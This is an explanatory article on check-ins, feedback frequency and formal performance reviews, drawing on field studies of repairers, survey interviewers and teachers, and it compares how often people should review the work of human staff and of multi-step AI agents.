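# Check-ins, feedback frequency and performance review: keeping workers and AI agents on track

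## What are check-ins, feedback and performance reviews for?

Managers commonly use check-ins, feedback and performance reviews to keep work on course. A check-in is a short contact in which a supervisor looks at work in progress and can correct it. Feedback is information given to workers about how well they have done a task. A performance review is a formal, periodic judgement of a worker's performance, often yearly and often with a rating. People who hand long tasks to AI systems now face a similar problem, since somebody has to decide when to look at the work.

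A new claims handler at an insurance company, for example, reads claims for water damage, checks each one against the customer's policy, works out what the insurer owes and writes to the customer. Every afternoon her supervisor goes through a couple of her unfinished files with her, which is a check-in. When he points out that she has been deducting the wrong excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears), he is giving her feedback. In December he fills in a form, rates her 3 out of 5 and recommends a pay rise, which is her performance review. All year the claims software logs how many files she closes each day. This is monitoring, which means observing work or collecting data on it, whether or not any feedback follows. The review interval is the working time between one check and the next, about a day in her case. The supervisor's span of control is the number of people who report directly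 to him, which is ten including her.

Official usage is a little looser. The *Performance Management Cycle* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US federal government's personnel agency, divides the subject into planning, monitoring, developing, rating and rewarding. "Monitoring" includes measurement and ongoing feedback, so it covers most of what a check-in does. Rating is a separate activity that sums up a whole appraisal period and affects pay increases and who keeps a job in layoffs. Recommended intervals vary. OPM's *Monitoring and Developing* advises bi-weekly check-ins (presumably one every two weeks) and immediate feedback when an employee finishes a task. The Department of Commerce's *Performance Management Handbook (Appraisal)* requires a progress review every quarter, with written feedback at mid-year and a written evaluation at the end.

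Now suppose the insurer gives part of its backlog to an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. It might open the claim, query the policy database, fill in the calculation and draft the letter. The operator is the person who gives the agent its task and is responsible for the result. Because an agent can take many steps in an hour, its review interval is often easier to count in steps than in working time.

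### Correcting, teaching and deterring

A check can find and correct errors in finished work and change how the worker does the next piece. It can also deter slack effort, because someone who expects a check has a reason to take care. A supervisor may do all three in one visit: he stops a wrong payment before it goes out, explains the rule that applies, and reminds the handler that he may inspect any file tomorrow. The three purposes are still worth distinguishing, because a practice that serves one well can be nearly useless for another.

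Economists have mostly studied supervision as a deterrent. Sen (2024), in *Supervision at work*, tested whether teaching better explains its effect. The study followed a Ugandan research organisation whose 68 interviewers had to visit some 3,330 farming households in 30 days. Supervisors made unannounced spot checks, sitting silently through an interview and often giving advice afterwards, generally too late to improve that interview. Sen randomised who was checked on which day, and gave the supervisors checklists for only eight of the questionnaire's twenty modules. Sen found no evidence that the improvement faded on days without a supervisor, or that interviewers cut corners on the modules supervisors watched less closely, as would be expected if they had improved purely out of fear.

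The lasting effect depended on the interviewer's experience. People new to this kind of survey began slowly, but after roughly one extra spot check in the first week, they finished interviews 6.8% faster (about seven minutes) through the remaining weeks, with no loss of quality. Experienced interviewers began fast and tended to skimp. The same extra check led them to record 5.3% more of the plots and crops they had to ask about, while taking 3.9% longer. Across all interviewers, the gain in recorded plots and crops was 2.9% and statistically weak (p = 0.082), so the evidence that spot checks teach interviewers rests on the subgroups. That evidence is still fairly good, because Sen's model predicts that supervisors will work on whatever each person is worst at, and both groups changed in the predicted directions.

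Check-ins may deter moral hazard, which here means the temptation to slacken when the employer cannot see the effort. *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* analyses a field experiment in which an auto-repair firm gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20% higher under the experiment, about the same effect as a 10% increase in the mechanics' commission. Some of that gain may have come from the checklists themselves, since they also remind mechanics to look at a belt they would otherwise have forgotten. Monitoring alone may achieve little. Ravid, White and colleagues pooled the research on electronic monitoring in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* and found no association with better performance where the monitoring had no explicit purpose.

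In the insurer's office, check-ins are mainly for correcting work, because the supervisor looks at the file while it is still open. Feedback is mainly for improving work on the next file. Monitoring can only deter unless someone uses the data to correct or teach.

The performance review comes too late to correct mistakes. By December, the customer whose claim the handler got wrong in March has long since been paid. The review mainly gives the employer a judgement on which to base pay, promotion and dismissal, and knowing that it is coming may keep employees' effort up in the meantime. Employers usually want to use it for training as well. *New approaches to dealing with performance management* (Murphy and DeNisi, 2023) describes a built-in conflict between these uses. Decisions about raises need a reliable measure of each employee's overall level, while training needs information about particular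 strengths and weaknesses, and appraisal systems that are good at obtaining one are often poor at obtaining the other. A 3 out of 5 may be enough to decide the handler's pay rise, but she will not learn from it that she misreads excess clauses.

### Errors that later work builds on

The value of correction depends on what happens to an error that nobody catches. If a worker gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all t steps right is p^t. At 99% per step and with no correction, that chance is about 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 and 13% for 200. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for task length. A task can run for ln(s)/ln(p) steps before the chance of finishing without an error falls to s. For an even chance, that is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement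 that would be hard to notice on any single step allows a task ten times as long.

Whether 37% is alarming depends on how the steps depend on one another. Suppose the handler settles 100 small, unrelated claims and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 right is 37%, but on average only one claim is wrong, and it is about as easy to fix next month as today.

Suppose instead that the 100 steps all belong to one large claim for a flooded factory, and that at step 5 she enters the wrong date for the flood. The date determines which year's policy applies, the policy sets the limit on cover, and the limit shapes the offer to the customer. Even if she does every later step correctly, the offer will be wrong. This is a compounding error, meaning one that later work builds on, so it takes more work to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. Rework means finding such an error,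 correcting it and redoing what depended on it, and here it could run to 95 steps.

(A misunderstanding is a different case again. If she has the excess rule wrong, she will repeat the error on every claim to which the rule applies. No file depends on another, so the damage grows only in proportion to the number of files, but it keeps growing until somebody tells her.)

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, which is often false. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks in language models, reports that errors cluster on a few hard steps. If 95 of 100 steps are certain to succeed and the other five each succeed 80% of the time, the average success rate is still 99%. The chance of finishing without an error is 33%, close to the 37% when every step succeeds 99% of the time. But a supervisor who knew which five steps were hard could check only those.

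It also assumes that errors are never corrected along the way. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a chain of 196 dependent tool calls as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. The task was to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint. At 99% accuracy per step and with no corrections, a chain that long would come out right only about 14% of the time. But the method included self-consistency, a check within the chain that takes little compute: it repeats the same small calculation several times and takes the most common answer. Agents' error rates on ordinary work have to be measured, and they vary widely with the task and the model.

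### What people and agents retain

People can remember what they learn from feedback for a long time. Once the handler understands the excess rule, she will probably apply it next week and in her next job without being reminded. The visits changed how Sen's interviewers worked, and the change was still there weeks later. People also react to being observed, sometimes by taking more care and sometimes with resentment, so a check can affect work that the supervisor never sees.

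An agent retains a correction differently. Its language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets in training. Unless someone retrains the model, the weights stay the same however often the operator explains the excess rule. The explanation goes into the context, the text the model processes to produce its next step, and can influence the rest of the task for as long as it remains there. When the next task starts with a fresh context, the correction is gone unless the operator or the agent has saved it in notes that the agent loads again. Giving an agent feedback is therefore more like amending a manual than training a colleague. Twenty handlers may need twenty explanations, but one amended note can reach every copy of the agent that loads it, though not every copy will necessarily follow it.

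The context also retains mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. They then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were, beyond the decline caused by the record's length. The paper calls this self-conditioning and contrasts it with people, who typically get better at a task with practice. Larger models were no less prone to it. Recent "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect, so it is not a fixed property of agents. Where it does occur, an operator has a reason to remove the error from the record rather than leave it there with a correction underneath.

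Deterrence has no obvious counterpart for an agent. The prospect of an inspection gives the handler a reason to take care because she knows she could lose a bonus or her job. An agent has neither, so the prospect doesn't give it a reason in the same way. A person who reviews an agent's work is mostly there to correct it and to write down whatever should carry over to the next task.

### The price of checking and the price of waiting

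Managers don't check everything because checks take time from both sides. *Background to the Debate (Pulakos)*, which introduces a published argument over whether employers should keep performance ratings, quotes a Corporate Leadership Council estimate that managers spend about 210 hours a year on formal performance management and employees about 40. For a manager, that is more than five working weeks, not counting informal check-ins. The claims supervisor would spend five hours a day on check-ins if he gave each of his ten people half an hour daily.

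Coaching can be worth more than the time it takes. By Sen's rough calculation, 204 supervisor-hours of coaching in the first week brought the Ugandan organisation gains worth 480 worker-hours, partly through better data and partly through shorter interviews. That is about 2.3 worker-hours for each supervisor-hour, and a supervisor-hour cost only 15% more than a worker-hour. But the gains came from lessons that lasted for weeks, and a correction to an AI agent helps only with the current task unless someone writes it down.

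Waiting to check work also has a downside. In the example of 100 dependent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, suppose a reviewer looks only at the end, finds the first error and has everything from that point redone. On average, about 37 steps need redoing. If the reviewer checks after every ten steps instead, the figure falls to about five. The nine additional checks save about 32 steps, so they are worthwhile only if each takes less work than about three and a half steps. A manager who knew the error rate and how much work checks and rework take could calculate the best interval in a similar way. This example optimistically assumes that the reviewer catches every error on the first look and that the worker makes no new ones while redoing steps.

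## Does more frequent feedback improve work?

Feedback usually improves work, but it makes it worse often enough that giving more feedback is not always a good idea. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical worker above about two-thirds of similar workers who received none. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance.

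Kluger and DeNisi explain the failures by where feedback directs the worker's attention. It can direct attention to the details of the task, to the effort of doing the task well, or to the worker's view of herself, and they found that feedback worked less well the closer attention came to the self. Suppose the claims supervisor says, "This policy has a £250 excess and you deducted £500." The handler thinks about the file. If he says, "You're one of the weaker people on the team," she may think about whether he likes her and whether she'll keep her job, which leaves less attention for the next file. Kluger and DeNisi also found that neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism explained the failures.

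Kluger and DeNisi called this theory preliminary, and wrote that the task's characteristics also mattered in ways nobody understood well. Later work supports parts of it. CIPD's *Performance feedback* (2022), an evidence review for the British professional body for human resources, concludes that people's reactions to feedback largely determine whether it helps, and that they are likely to turn away from the task when feedback threatens their self-esteem. It also cites a randomised study in which positive feedback worked better than negative feedback on tasks that called for creativity, but worse on tasks that called for vigilance. Checking claims for errors is closer to vigilance, so the supervisor can't assume that praise is the safer choice.

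A manager who gives the wrong kind of feedback every week does harm more often than one who gives it every quarter. Even feedback that is only about the task can come too often.

### Weekly and monthly reports in a repair company

*The Performance Effect of Feedback Frequency and Detail* (Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez, 2017) reports what is probably the most informative field experiment on the question. The researchers worked with Multiasistencia, a Spanish company that manages home repairs for insurers, and varied the feedback that 800 plumbers, masons, painters and other repairers received. Their March 2016 working paper gives the details, though its figures may differ slightly from the published ones.

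After a repair, the company's call centre asked the customer how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The company counted anyone who answered 6 or lower as a "detractor". It had just introduced a monthly bonus with three targets and paid €0.70 per repair for each target that a repairer met. One target was to have no detractors in a month with fewer than 30 repairs, at most one with 30 to 60 repairs, and at most two with more than 60. The other targets were to finish on time and to schedule every job through a handheld device.

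For three months, each repairer received reports either weekly or monthly. Half the repairers saw only their total number of detractors, and the other half saw a list of the jobs that had produced detractors. With the list, a plumber could think back to a particular job and try to work out what had gone wrong. The repairers didn't know they were part of an experiment.

| Feedback on detractors | Share of detractors, January–April 2013 | Share of detractors, May–July 2013 |
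|---|---|---|
| Monthly, total only (control) | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Monthly, with list of jobs | 14.2% | 8.4% |
| Weekly, total only | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Weekly, with list of jobs | 14.5% | 11.2% |

Every group improved, possibly because of the bonus, the feedback or both. The group with detailed monthly reports improved most. Its final share of detractors was about 2 percentage points, or a fifth, lower than the control group's, and it had improved by 3.4 points more than the control group since the spring. Neither weekly group did significantly better than the control group.

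Among repairers who saw only totals, weekly and monthly reports led to the same result, so weekly feedback was not always worse. Weekly reporting does seem to have cancelled the benefit of detailed reports, though the strength of the evidence depends on the comparison. The weekly and monthly groups with detailed reports differed clearly during the experiment (p = 0.006), but the difference is less certain once the analysis allows for where each group started (p = 0.116 in the simplest version).

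Multiasistencia's managers were so sure that weekly reports would work better than monthly ones that they insisted on putting about 300 people in each weekly group and only about 100 in each monthly one. After seeing the early results, they moved everyone to detailed monthly reports.

### Why the weekly reports didn't help

Four weekly reports contain everything in a monthly report and arrive sooner, so a repairer with a perfect memory could not do worse with weekly reports than with monthly ones. Casas-Arce and colleagues therefore argue that the repairers gave too much weight to the latest report. A repairer who acts only on the latest report uses a month of evidence when reports are monthly, but only a week of evidence when they are weekly.

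A rival explanation is that people gave up. A plumber with 25 jobs a month who learns on the first Monday that he has a detractor knows he has already lost that part of his bonus. Repairers who had a detractor in the first week and heard about it did worse over the rest of the month than those who had one and didn't hear. *When Less (Frequent) Is More*, in Strategic Finance, accepts that some repairers gave up, but says that if this were the only explanation, the company should change the bonus and leave the reports alone.

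But the bonus started afresh each month, so a bad last week in May gave nobody a reason to slacken in June. The weekly groups nevertheless did worse than the control group in the first week of a month when the week before had brought a detractor. (A joint test across the three groups was not significant, at p = 0.137, so this result can't carry the argument alone.)

The spread of results is better evidence. If bad news led the plumbers to change their methods on thin evidence, some changes would have helped and others hurt, so their results should have spread out. If it only discouraged them, they should all have got somewhat worse, and their results should have become more alike. After a week with a detractor, the variance of performance was about twice as high in the weekly groups as in the monthly ones (0.053 against 0.026, p = 0.001). This is persuasive but indirect, since nobody recorded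 what the plumbers did differently.

The group that had received detailed monthly reports lost its advantage in the four months after everyone switched to the same reports. The researchers conclude that the effects of information are short-lived, because people drop old reports when new ones arrive. If so, the repairers were unlike Sen's interviewers in Uganda, who were still working differently weeks after a spot check. A more encouraging explanation is that the other groups caught up once they had the same lists of jobs.

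### Reacting to chance

A weekly report can easily mislead when it covers only a few customers. Suppose each of a plumber's customers has a 10% chance of being dissatisfied. The call centre surveys 16 of them a month, or four a week, which is roughly the rate for repairers in the experiment. The chance that all four customers in a week are satisfied is 0.9^4, or 66%. In the other 34% of weeks, his report shows that at least a quarter of his customers were dissatisfied. Over twelve weeks, he can expect about four such reports, even though the quality of his work has not changed.

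In a monthly report, the rate reaches a quarter only if four or more of the 16 customers are dissatisfied. The chance of that is about 7%, so he would see such a report roughly every 15 months.

Suppose he responds to the first alarming report by chatting more with customers. The next weekly report has a 66% chance of being clean whatever he does, so he will probably conclude that chatting works. A few weeks later another detractor appears, and he decides that customers want him to finish quickly and leave. He could try hard for a year in this way without learning anything. If he added up four weekly reports before deciding, he would know as much as someone with a monthly report.

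Waiting longer for a report also delays the discovery of real problems. If a careless new assistant pushes the plumber's true detractor rate up to 40%, there is an 87% chance that the first weekly report will contain at least one detractor, whereas a monthly report might be three weeks away. But one detractor out of four could be the result of either the assistant or bad luck. More frequent reports detect real changes sooner but raise more false alarms, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how noisy the results are and how often something really changes.

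Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is timely information always better?*, studied this in the laboratory with a "newsvendor" problem, in which people must order stock before knowing the demand. Ordering too much leaves unsold goods, and ordering too little loses sales. The participants, who were undergraduates according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, made worse decisions when they received reports more often, particularly when demand fluctuated a lot at random. More frequent reports should in theory help people respond sooner when demand shifts, but Lurie and Swaminathan found that the participants concentrated too much on recent data and didn't adequately compare different periods. Georgia Tech gives the example of a retailer choosing between daily, weekly and monthly sales figures for tomato soup, where many would pick the daily figures because they think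 these give them an edge.

Both experiments point in the same direction, even though one involved students ordering imaginary stock and the other involved repairers with a bonus at stake. The repairers' reports covered only the latest period, so anyone who wanted earlier results had to find old emails. The students' reports, as Casas-Arce and colleagues point out, included all their past results. Including past results in a report may therefore not be enough to make people use them.

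The extra information seems to cause the trouble, since being able to act more often can be useful. *Supply Chain Decision Making* describes an experiment with the "beer game", a simulation in which players at different stages of a supply chain order from one another. Shorter ordering and delivery cycles made the chain more efficient. Showing all the players the sales to final customers helped with some patterns of demand but not others.

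Lam and colleagues (2011) give a reason besides noise to limit feedback. They describe performance as rising with feedback frequency up to a point and then falling, in an inverted U. A plausible reason is that digesting feedback leaves people with less attention for the work. The peak presumably varies with the task, so a manager can use the inverted U as a reason to avoid extremes, but not to choose between daily and weekly reports.

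### Prompt feedback is different from frequent feedback

Frequency is how many times a worker receives feedback in a given period. Delay is how long after the work the feedback arrives. A company that moves from monthly to weekly reports increases the frequency, cuts the delay and shortens the stretch of work that each report covers, so an experiment like Multiasistencia's can't fully separate the effects of these changes. But a manager doesn't have to change all three together. He could send a report every Monday that covers the previous four weeks. The reports would be frequent and fairly prompt, but no noisier than monthly ones.

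In *Go beyond (your) average*, Steen and von Bieberstein (2019) review research on the timing and frequency of feedback. They find broad support for immediate over delayed feedback, but mixed results for frequency. The studies they cite in favour of immediate feedback include Mason and Redmon's quality-control simulation. One would expect immediate feedback to help in quality control. An item either has the defect or it doesn't, so a single piece of feedback is reliable, and an inspector who hears at once that she missed a scratch can still remember what she was looking at. An hour and several hundred items later, the same information would be much harder to use. A single piece of feedback is less reliable in the plumber's case, because one unhappy customer may only have been in a bad mood.

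Immediate feedback can still reduce learning. *How the timing of performance feedback impacts incentive-based individual performance*, a University of Texas dissertation, found that immediate feedback on results improved current performance but could make people less inclined to seek opportunities to learn, which lowered later performance. Very specific feedback carries a similar risk, because people may come to rely on it and stop working things out themselves. If the supervisor corrected the handler's sums within seconds, the handler's files would be correct, but she might never read the excess clause.

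So the right delay depends partly on what the feedback is for. A supervisor who wants to stop a wrong payment should speak up before it goes out, even if the handler learns less as a result. If he mainly wants her to learn and the mistake is harmless, he can let her finish and then ask her to find it herself.

### The case for daily feedback

Most studies have favoured more frequent feedback, as Casas-Arce and colleagues acknowledge. Many come from organisational behaviour management, a field that applies behavioural psychology to work by measuring specific actions and prompting or rewarding them. Steen and von Bieberstein summarise several. At a petrol station, So and colleagues found that customer service improved slightly but consistently when staff received feedback daily instead of weekly. Kang and colleagues found that more frequent feedback improved performance when people received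 incentive payments. In a warehouse, Goomas and colleagues found large productivity gains when workers could continuously compare their pace with a standard time for the task. Chhokar and Wallin, however, found that more frequent feedback had no effect on safety.

These studies are weaker evidence about frequency than you would expect from how many there are, because many of them also changed something else, such as the amount of detail or training. The warehouse workers, for instance, received a standard to aim at as well as a constant stream of information, and the standard may have caused much of the effect.

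Still, the petrol-station result is hard to dismiss, and it need not conflict with the Spanish one. Petrol-station staff can decide to greet every customer, and feedback on whether they did so is accurate after a single shift, whereas a plumber can't decide what score a customer will give. Daily feedback would probably work better on actions than on results that depend heavily on luck. This is a likely explanation for the difference, but no experiment here has tested it by giving the same workers both kinds of feedback.

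Whether feedback contains anything new also matters. Multiasistencia's repairers received weekly or monthly figures on their punctuality and use of the handheld device too, and the weekly and monthly groups did equally well on both. The repairers already knew whether they had finished on time, so a report on it could only remind them that the company cared about punctuality.

Steen and von Bieberstein found something similar in an experiment with 164 stewards who sell drinks and snacks from a trolley on Swiss trains. The stewards earn a bonus if they outsell colleagues on comparable shifts, and all of them received a monthly summary of their relative performance. Some also saw daily messages about the shift they were working, which gave their own recent average sales, the average for all stewards, or both. Revenue rose by up to 3.3% among those who saw only the average for all stewards and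 by up to 3.9% among those who saw both. Seeing only their own average made no significant difference, perhaps because they could have kept track of it themselves.

Most of the gain came from stewards who normally sold slightly less than average. The best and worst sellers did not react significantly, probably because the best were already sure of a bonus and the worst had little hope of one. The messages were much more useful than a report of the previous day's sales, which would depend partly on luck. They came daily, but each figure was an average over the recent past, so one quiet train would not have changed it much. They also arrived while the steward could still increase his sales, by walking faster or offering a biscuit with the coffee.

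### Who delivers the feedback

Until recently, most workers got their performance figures from a supervisor, if they got them at all. The supervisor could leave out a bad day, wait for a pattern, or explain that snow had lowered everyone's numbers, but could also play favourites. Bernstein and Li (2026), in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, tested what happens when workers can see the figures for themselves.

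One experiment took place at a large American gas utility, where sensors in mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices recorded how they spent each day. Only supervisors could see the data, which they generally passed on in their daily conversations with the mechanics. Mechanics at four work centres were then given direct access to the figures for themselves and their teammates, while those at seven other centres were not. The information was the same as before, and the main change was that mechanics no longer depended on a supervisor to get it.

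Time the company classed as nonproductive fell by 11% compared with the control group. Productive time, which brings in revenue, did not rise noticeably. Bernstein and Li conclude that the mechanics were mostly avoiding the bad category and moved their time to whichever other category was most convenient. One participant said that the data led people to "conform, not excel". The study covered only eleven work centres, so local events at one or two could have affected the size of the result. But the mechanics' comments fit the result, since they talked much more about not wanting to stand out than about becoming more productive.

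The effect was larger among mechanics who felt that their supervisors gave them little support, and who may have found the screen more helpful than their supervisors. It was also larger among people who cared more about external rewards and less about the work itself. A company with supportive supervisors and staff who are interested in their work should therefore expect a smaller than average effect from giving workers access to the data.

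Bernstein and Li's experiment can't show that workers should choose how often they receive feedback. The mechanics liked being able to look at the figures whenever they wanted, but they were given the data and the choice of when to look at it together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Choice would let a novice look often and an expert seldom. The risk is that the plumber with the unlucky week might check his score every morning.

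Steen and von Bieberstein describe a furniture company where Barankay found that a private ranking, updated every day, reduced sales. Kluger and DeNisi's theory offers one explanation, which is that a rank draws attention to the person without showing them how to sell more. Steen and von Bieberstein suggest another, that the salespeople depended on a few big customers and so could do little on any given day to improve their rank. Both explanations are reasons not to send people their rank daily, and the second would apply to almost any measure that changes in large, rare jumps.

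### When more frequent feedback helps

A single company may need to give feedback at several frequencies. In the insurer's office, the supervisor can tell for certain from one file that an excess is wrong, and the handler can correct it immediately. He should tell her the same day, before she repeats the error, since she won't be reacting to random variation.

If only four of her customers answer a satisfaction survey each week, the supervisor would do better to go through a month of answers with her, with the files open so that she can see what the unhappy customers had in common. He could do this weekly if she had 50 answers a week. The right interval depends on the number of answers behind each report, so it gets shorter as the volume of work rises.

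The right interval between feedback is longer for slow work. Multiasistencia's repairers finished jobs within days and did several a day, and Casas-Arce and colleagues warn against applying their weekly and monthly intervals to longer or rarer tasks. A claims handler who spends three months on the flooded factory will produce one settlement, so in most weeks there would be no settlement to give her feedback on. Her supervisor can still check the steps she has completed. At the other extreme, a broker may need market information within seconds, even if some of it makes him nervous.

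A badly designed bonus can make even a sensible feedback interval work poorly. If the insurer offers a monthly bonus that disappears after the second complaint, some handlers will learn from their weekly reports by the tenth of the month that they have already lost it. A bonus that falls a little with each complaint would leave them a reason to keep trying.

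## What do formal performance reviews add?

The rating in a yearly review depends heavily on which manager gives it, so it is less exact than it looks. But a study of schoolteachers gives good reason to think a thorough evaluation can improve people's work for years afterwards.

### The steps of a yearly review

In the claims office, the cycle starts in January, when the supervisor and the handler agree on her goals. She might aim to keep payment errors below 2% and to learn how to settle commercial claims. CIPD reports that feedback helps more when goals are specific and challenging, as long as the task is fairly simple. For work that is complex or still being learned, goals about what to learn tend to work better than goals about results. The insurer would therefore be wise not to set a target for how many commercial claims she settles in her first year.

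Over the following months the supervisor collects evidence, such as notes from check-ins, the claims log and complaints. In November he weighs the evidence and proposes a rating of 3 out of 5. He then takes his ten ratings to a calibration meeting, where managers compare and justify their proposed ratings. If another supervisor wants to give his whole team 4s and 5s, the others can ask him why. Some employers also fix the share of people who can receive each rating. This limits overly generous ratings, but it can be unfair to a team that really is good.

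In December the supervisor tells the handler her rating, explains it and hears her side. The handler probably expected a higher rating, since people consistently rate themselves higher than their supervisors do. The rating then goes to whoever sets her pay. The critics of ratings in Pulakos's *Background to the Debate* cite a 2013 survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 89% of companies linked pay decisions to ratings.

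Pichler, Beenen and Wood, in *Feedback Frequency and Appraisal Reactions*, describe a similar cycle as an ideal, with frequent feedback between the planning and the final meeting. They contrast it with a shortened version, typically one meeting a year that covers last year's work and next year's goals, with no feedback between meetings.

### What a check-in can't do

A check-in concerns one person's work, but an employer often has to compare people. Suppose the insurer has 40 handlers in four teams and money for three large pay rises. No supervisor has watched all 40 at work, so the company needs a common scale, however rough, to choose among them.

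A yearly review can also reveal slow changes. The claims supervisor looks at two of the handler's files a day, or about 120 a quarter. If her error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, he will find about 12 errors in a quarter instead of six. On any given day, though, he will most likely find nothing wrong, with a 90% chance before the change and 81% after it. He may not notice the decline until he adds up his notes. (He could do this without giving her a rating, and he could do it every quarter.)

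An employer who wants to dismiss someone for poor work also needs a record of it, and yearly reviews often fail to provide one. The critics of ratings point out that when companies try to dismiss people, they often find that managers haven't documented the poor performance or have given nearly everyone high ratings. If the handler has received a 4 every year, her reviews will help her challenge a dismissal more than they will help the insurer defend it.

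### How much a rating depends on the rater

Researchers need several people to rate the same worker to separate the worker's performance from a manager's rating habits. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, used two sets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. The researchers then split the variance of the ratings, a measure of how much they differ, by source.

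| Source of variance | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own habits | 62% | 53% |
| The performance of the person rated | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The remaining few per cent come from the rater's position, because bosses as a group see a person somewhat differently than subordinates do. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010) argue in *Rater source effects are alive and well after all* that earlier statistical models understated this effect.

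If performance accounts for 25% of the variance in ratings, a single rating has a correlation of 0.5 with performance (the square root of 0.25). Suppose two handlers have different supervisors, and each supervisor rates his own handler. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the better handler will receive the higher rating about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. The comparison is probably more reliable when one supervisor rates both handlers, because his general strictness affects both ratings equally. But if he likes one of them more, that will still raise her rating relative to the other's.

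A correlation of 0.5 is weak support for deciding one person's pay, but ratings with that correlation still carry meaningful information, and they become more useful when an employer averages several. Harvard Business Review's *Most HR Data Is Bad Data* (2015) therefore goes too far in drawing the popular conclusion from this research that a rating doesn't really measure the person rated.

The ratings that Scullen and colleagues analysed also differ from the handler's because they were meant for training and most of them didn't come from bosses. But the result holds up reasonably well for bosses. Ellington and Wilson (2017), in *The Performance Appraisal Milieu*, cite estimates that raters account for 43% to 58% of the variance in supervisors' ratings. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, analysed two newer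 samples of supervisor ratings and attributed more than 49% of the variance to raters and more than 27% to general performance.

Jackson and colleagues also report the usual estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker, about 0.52. If r is that correlation, the reliability of an average of k supervisors' ratings is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.52, it takes four supervisors to reach a reliability of 0.8, but the handler has only one supervisor.

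Some of the disagreement between supervisors comes from seeing different parts of a person's work, rather than from bias. One may see the handler mostly on the phone with customers and another may see mostly her paperwork, and she may be better at one than the other. Jackson and colleagues cite research in fields such as healthcare where two raters watched the same person at the same time, which provisionally put their agreement at around 0.8. That is much higher than 0.52, though this may be partly because those raters had more specific behaviour to judge. If even a moderate part of the differences between raters comes from real differences in what they saw, supervisor ratings are closer to the usual standards of reliability. Nobody knows how large that part is, so Jackson and colleagues had to approximate it from research on assessment centres, where trained assessors watch people do standard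 exercises.

A manager's rating habits may also come partly from his workplace. Ellington and Wilson examined ratings from a large state law enforcement agency and concluded that much of the variation usually attributed to individual raters may reflect differences between organisational units. If everyone in one office treats 4 as the normal rating, a new supervisor there will probably do the same. A calibration meeting could correct this if managers from different offices attend. It is less likely to correct a manager's mistaken opinion of one handler, because the other managers have rarely seen her work.

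It hardly matters to the handler's pay whether her supervisor is biased, follows a strict office norm or happened to look at her worst files. If the supervisor across the corridor would have given her a 4, she has lost money for a reason that has little to do with her work.

### Teachers who improved after an evaluation

People can learn something even from an imprecise evaluation. In *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance*, Taylor and Tyler (2012) measured how an unusually thorough evaluation in Cincinnati's public schools affected 105 mid-career maths teachers in grades four to eight. The teachers had worked for eight to seventeen years before their first rigorous evaluation.

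During the evaluation year, an experienced teacher from outside the school typically watched three lessons, and the principal or another administrator watched a fourth. Teachers knew the week of the first visit but had no warning of the others. The evaluators scored teachers on dozens of skills, including whether they asked thought-provoking questions and gave pupils time to answer. They sent written feedback after each visit and met the teacher at least once to discuss it.

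Taylor and Tyler compared the test scores of pupils each teacher taught before, during and after being evaluated, adjusting for the pupils' earlier scores and the teacher's growing experience. The district had set the timetable years in advance, mostly by year of hire, so few teachers could choose a year when they had a good class. The evaluation didn't use test scores, so generous evaluators couldn't have produced the result.

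In the years after the evaluation, pupils scored 0.112 standard deviations higher in maths than the same teacher's pupils had before it. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 55th. The gain during the evaluation year was only 0.052, which was not statistically significant. If the teachers had worked harder just because someone was watching, one would expect the gain to be largest in that year and then to fade. The pattern was much the same when Taylor and Tyler looked separately at the first, second and later years after the evaluation, but the later estimates are less precise.

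The weakest teachers improved most. The best teachers didn't show a matching decline, which makes it less likely that the weakest improved only because people tend to do better after an unusually bad year.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and Taylor and Tyler couldn't rule out that the teachers were already improving slightly before the evaluation. Some teachers also left the district or stopped teaching maths in those grades afterwards. If the evaluation did nothing for them, the average gain falls to about 0.087, which is still respectable. More worryingly, there was no gain in reading. Taylor and Tyler suggest that teachers have less influence on reading because children also learn it at home. That is plausible, but it leaves open how far the result extends to other kinds of work.

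The final ratings probably had little to do with the improvement. More than 90% of teachers were in the top two of four categories, and the consequences for tenured teachers were weak. In other years, an administrator gave the same teachers an ordinary annual evaluation, which nearly everyone passed and which Taylor and Tyler call essentially perfunctory. They think the detailed feedback on individual lessons mattered more than the overall score. If so, the Cincinnati evaluation worked much like Sen's spot checks in Uganda, with a better checklist and more expert visitors, and it supports careful observation more strongly than it supports rating people every year.

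Cincinnati typically evaluated each teacher in this way once every five years, mainly because of the cost. Taylor and Tyler expect that yearly evaluations would each bring smaller gains, because the teachers they studied had gone so long without detailed feedback.

### Whether people accept the review

CIPD found that perceived fairness has a medium to large influence on how feedback affects performance. People are more likely to consider a process fair when it is consistent and lets them respond.

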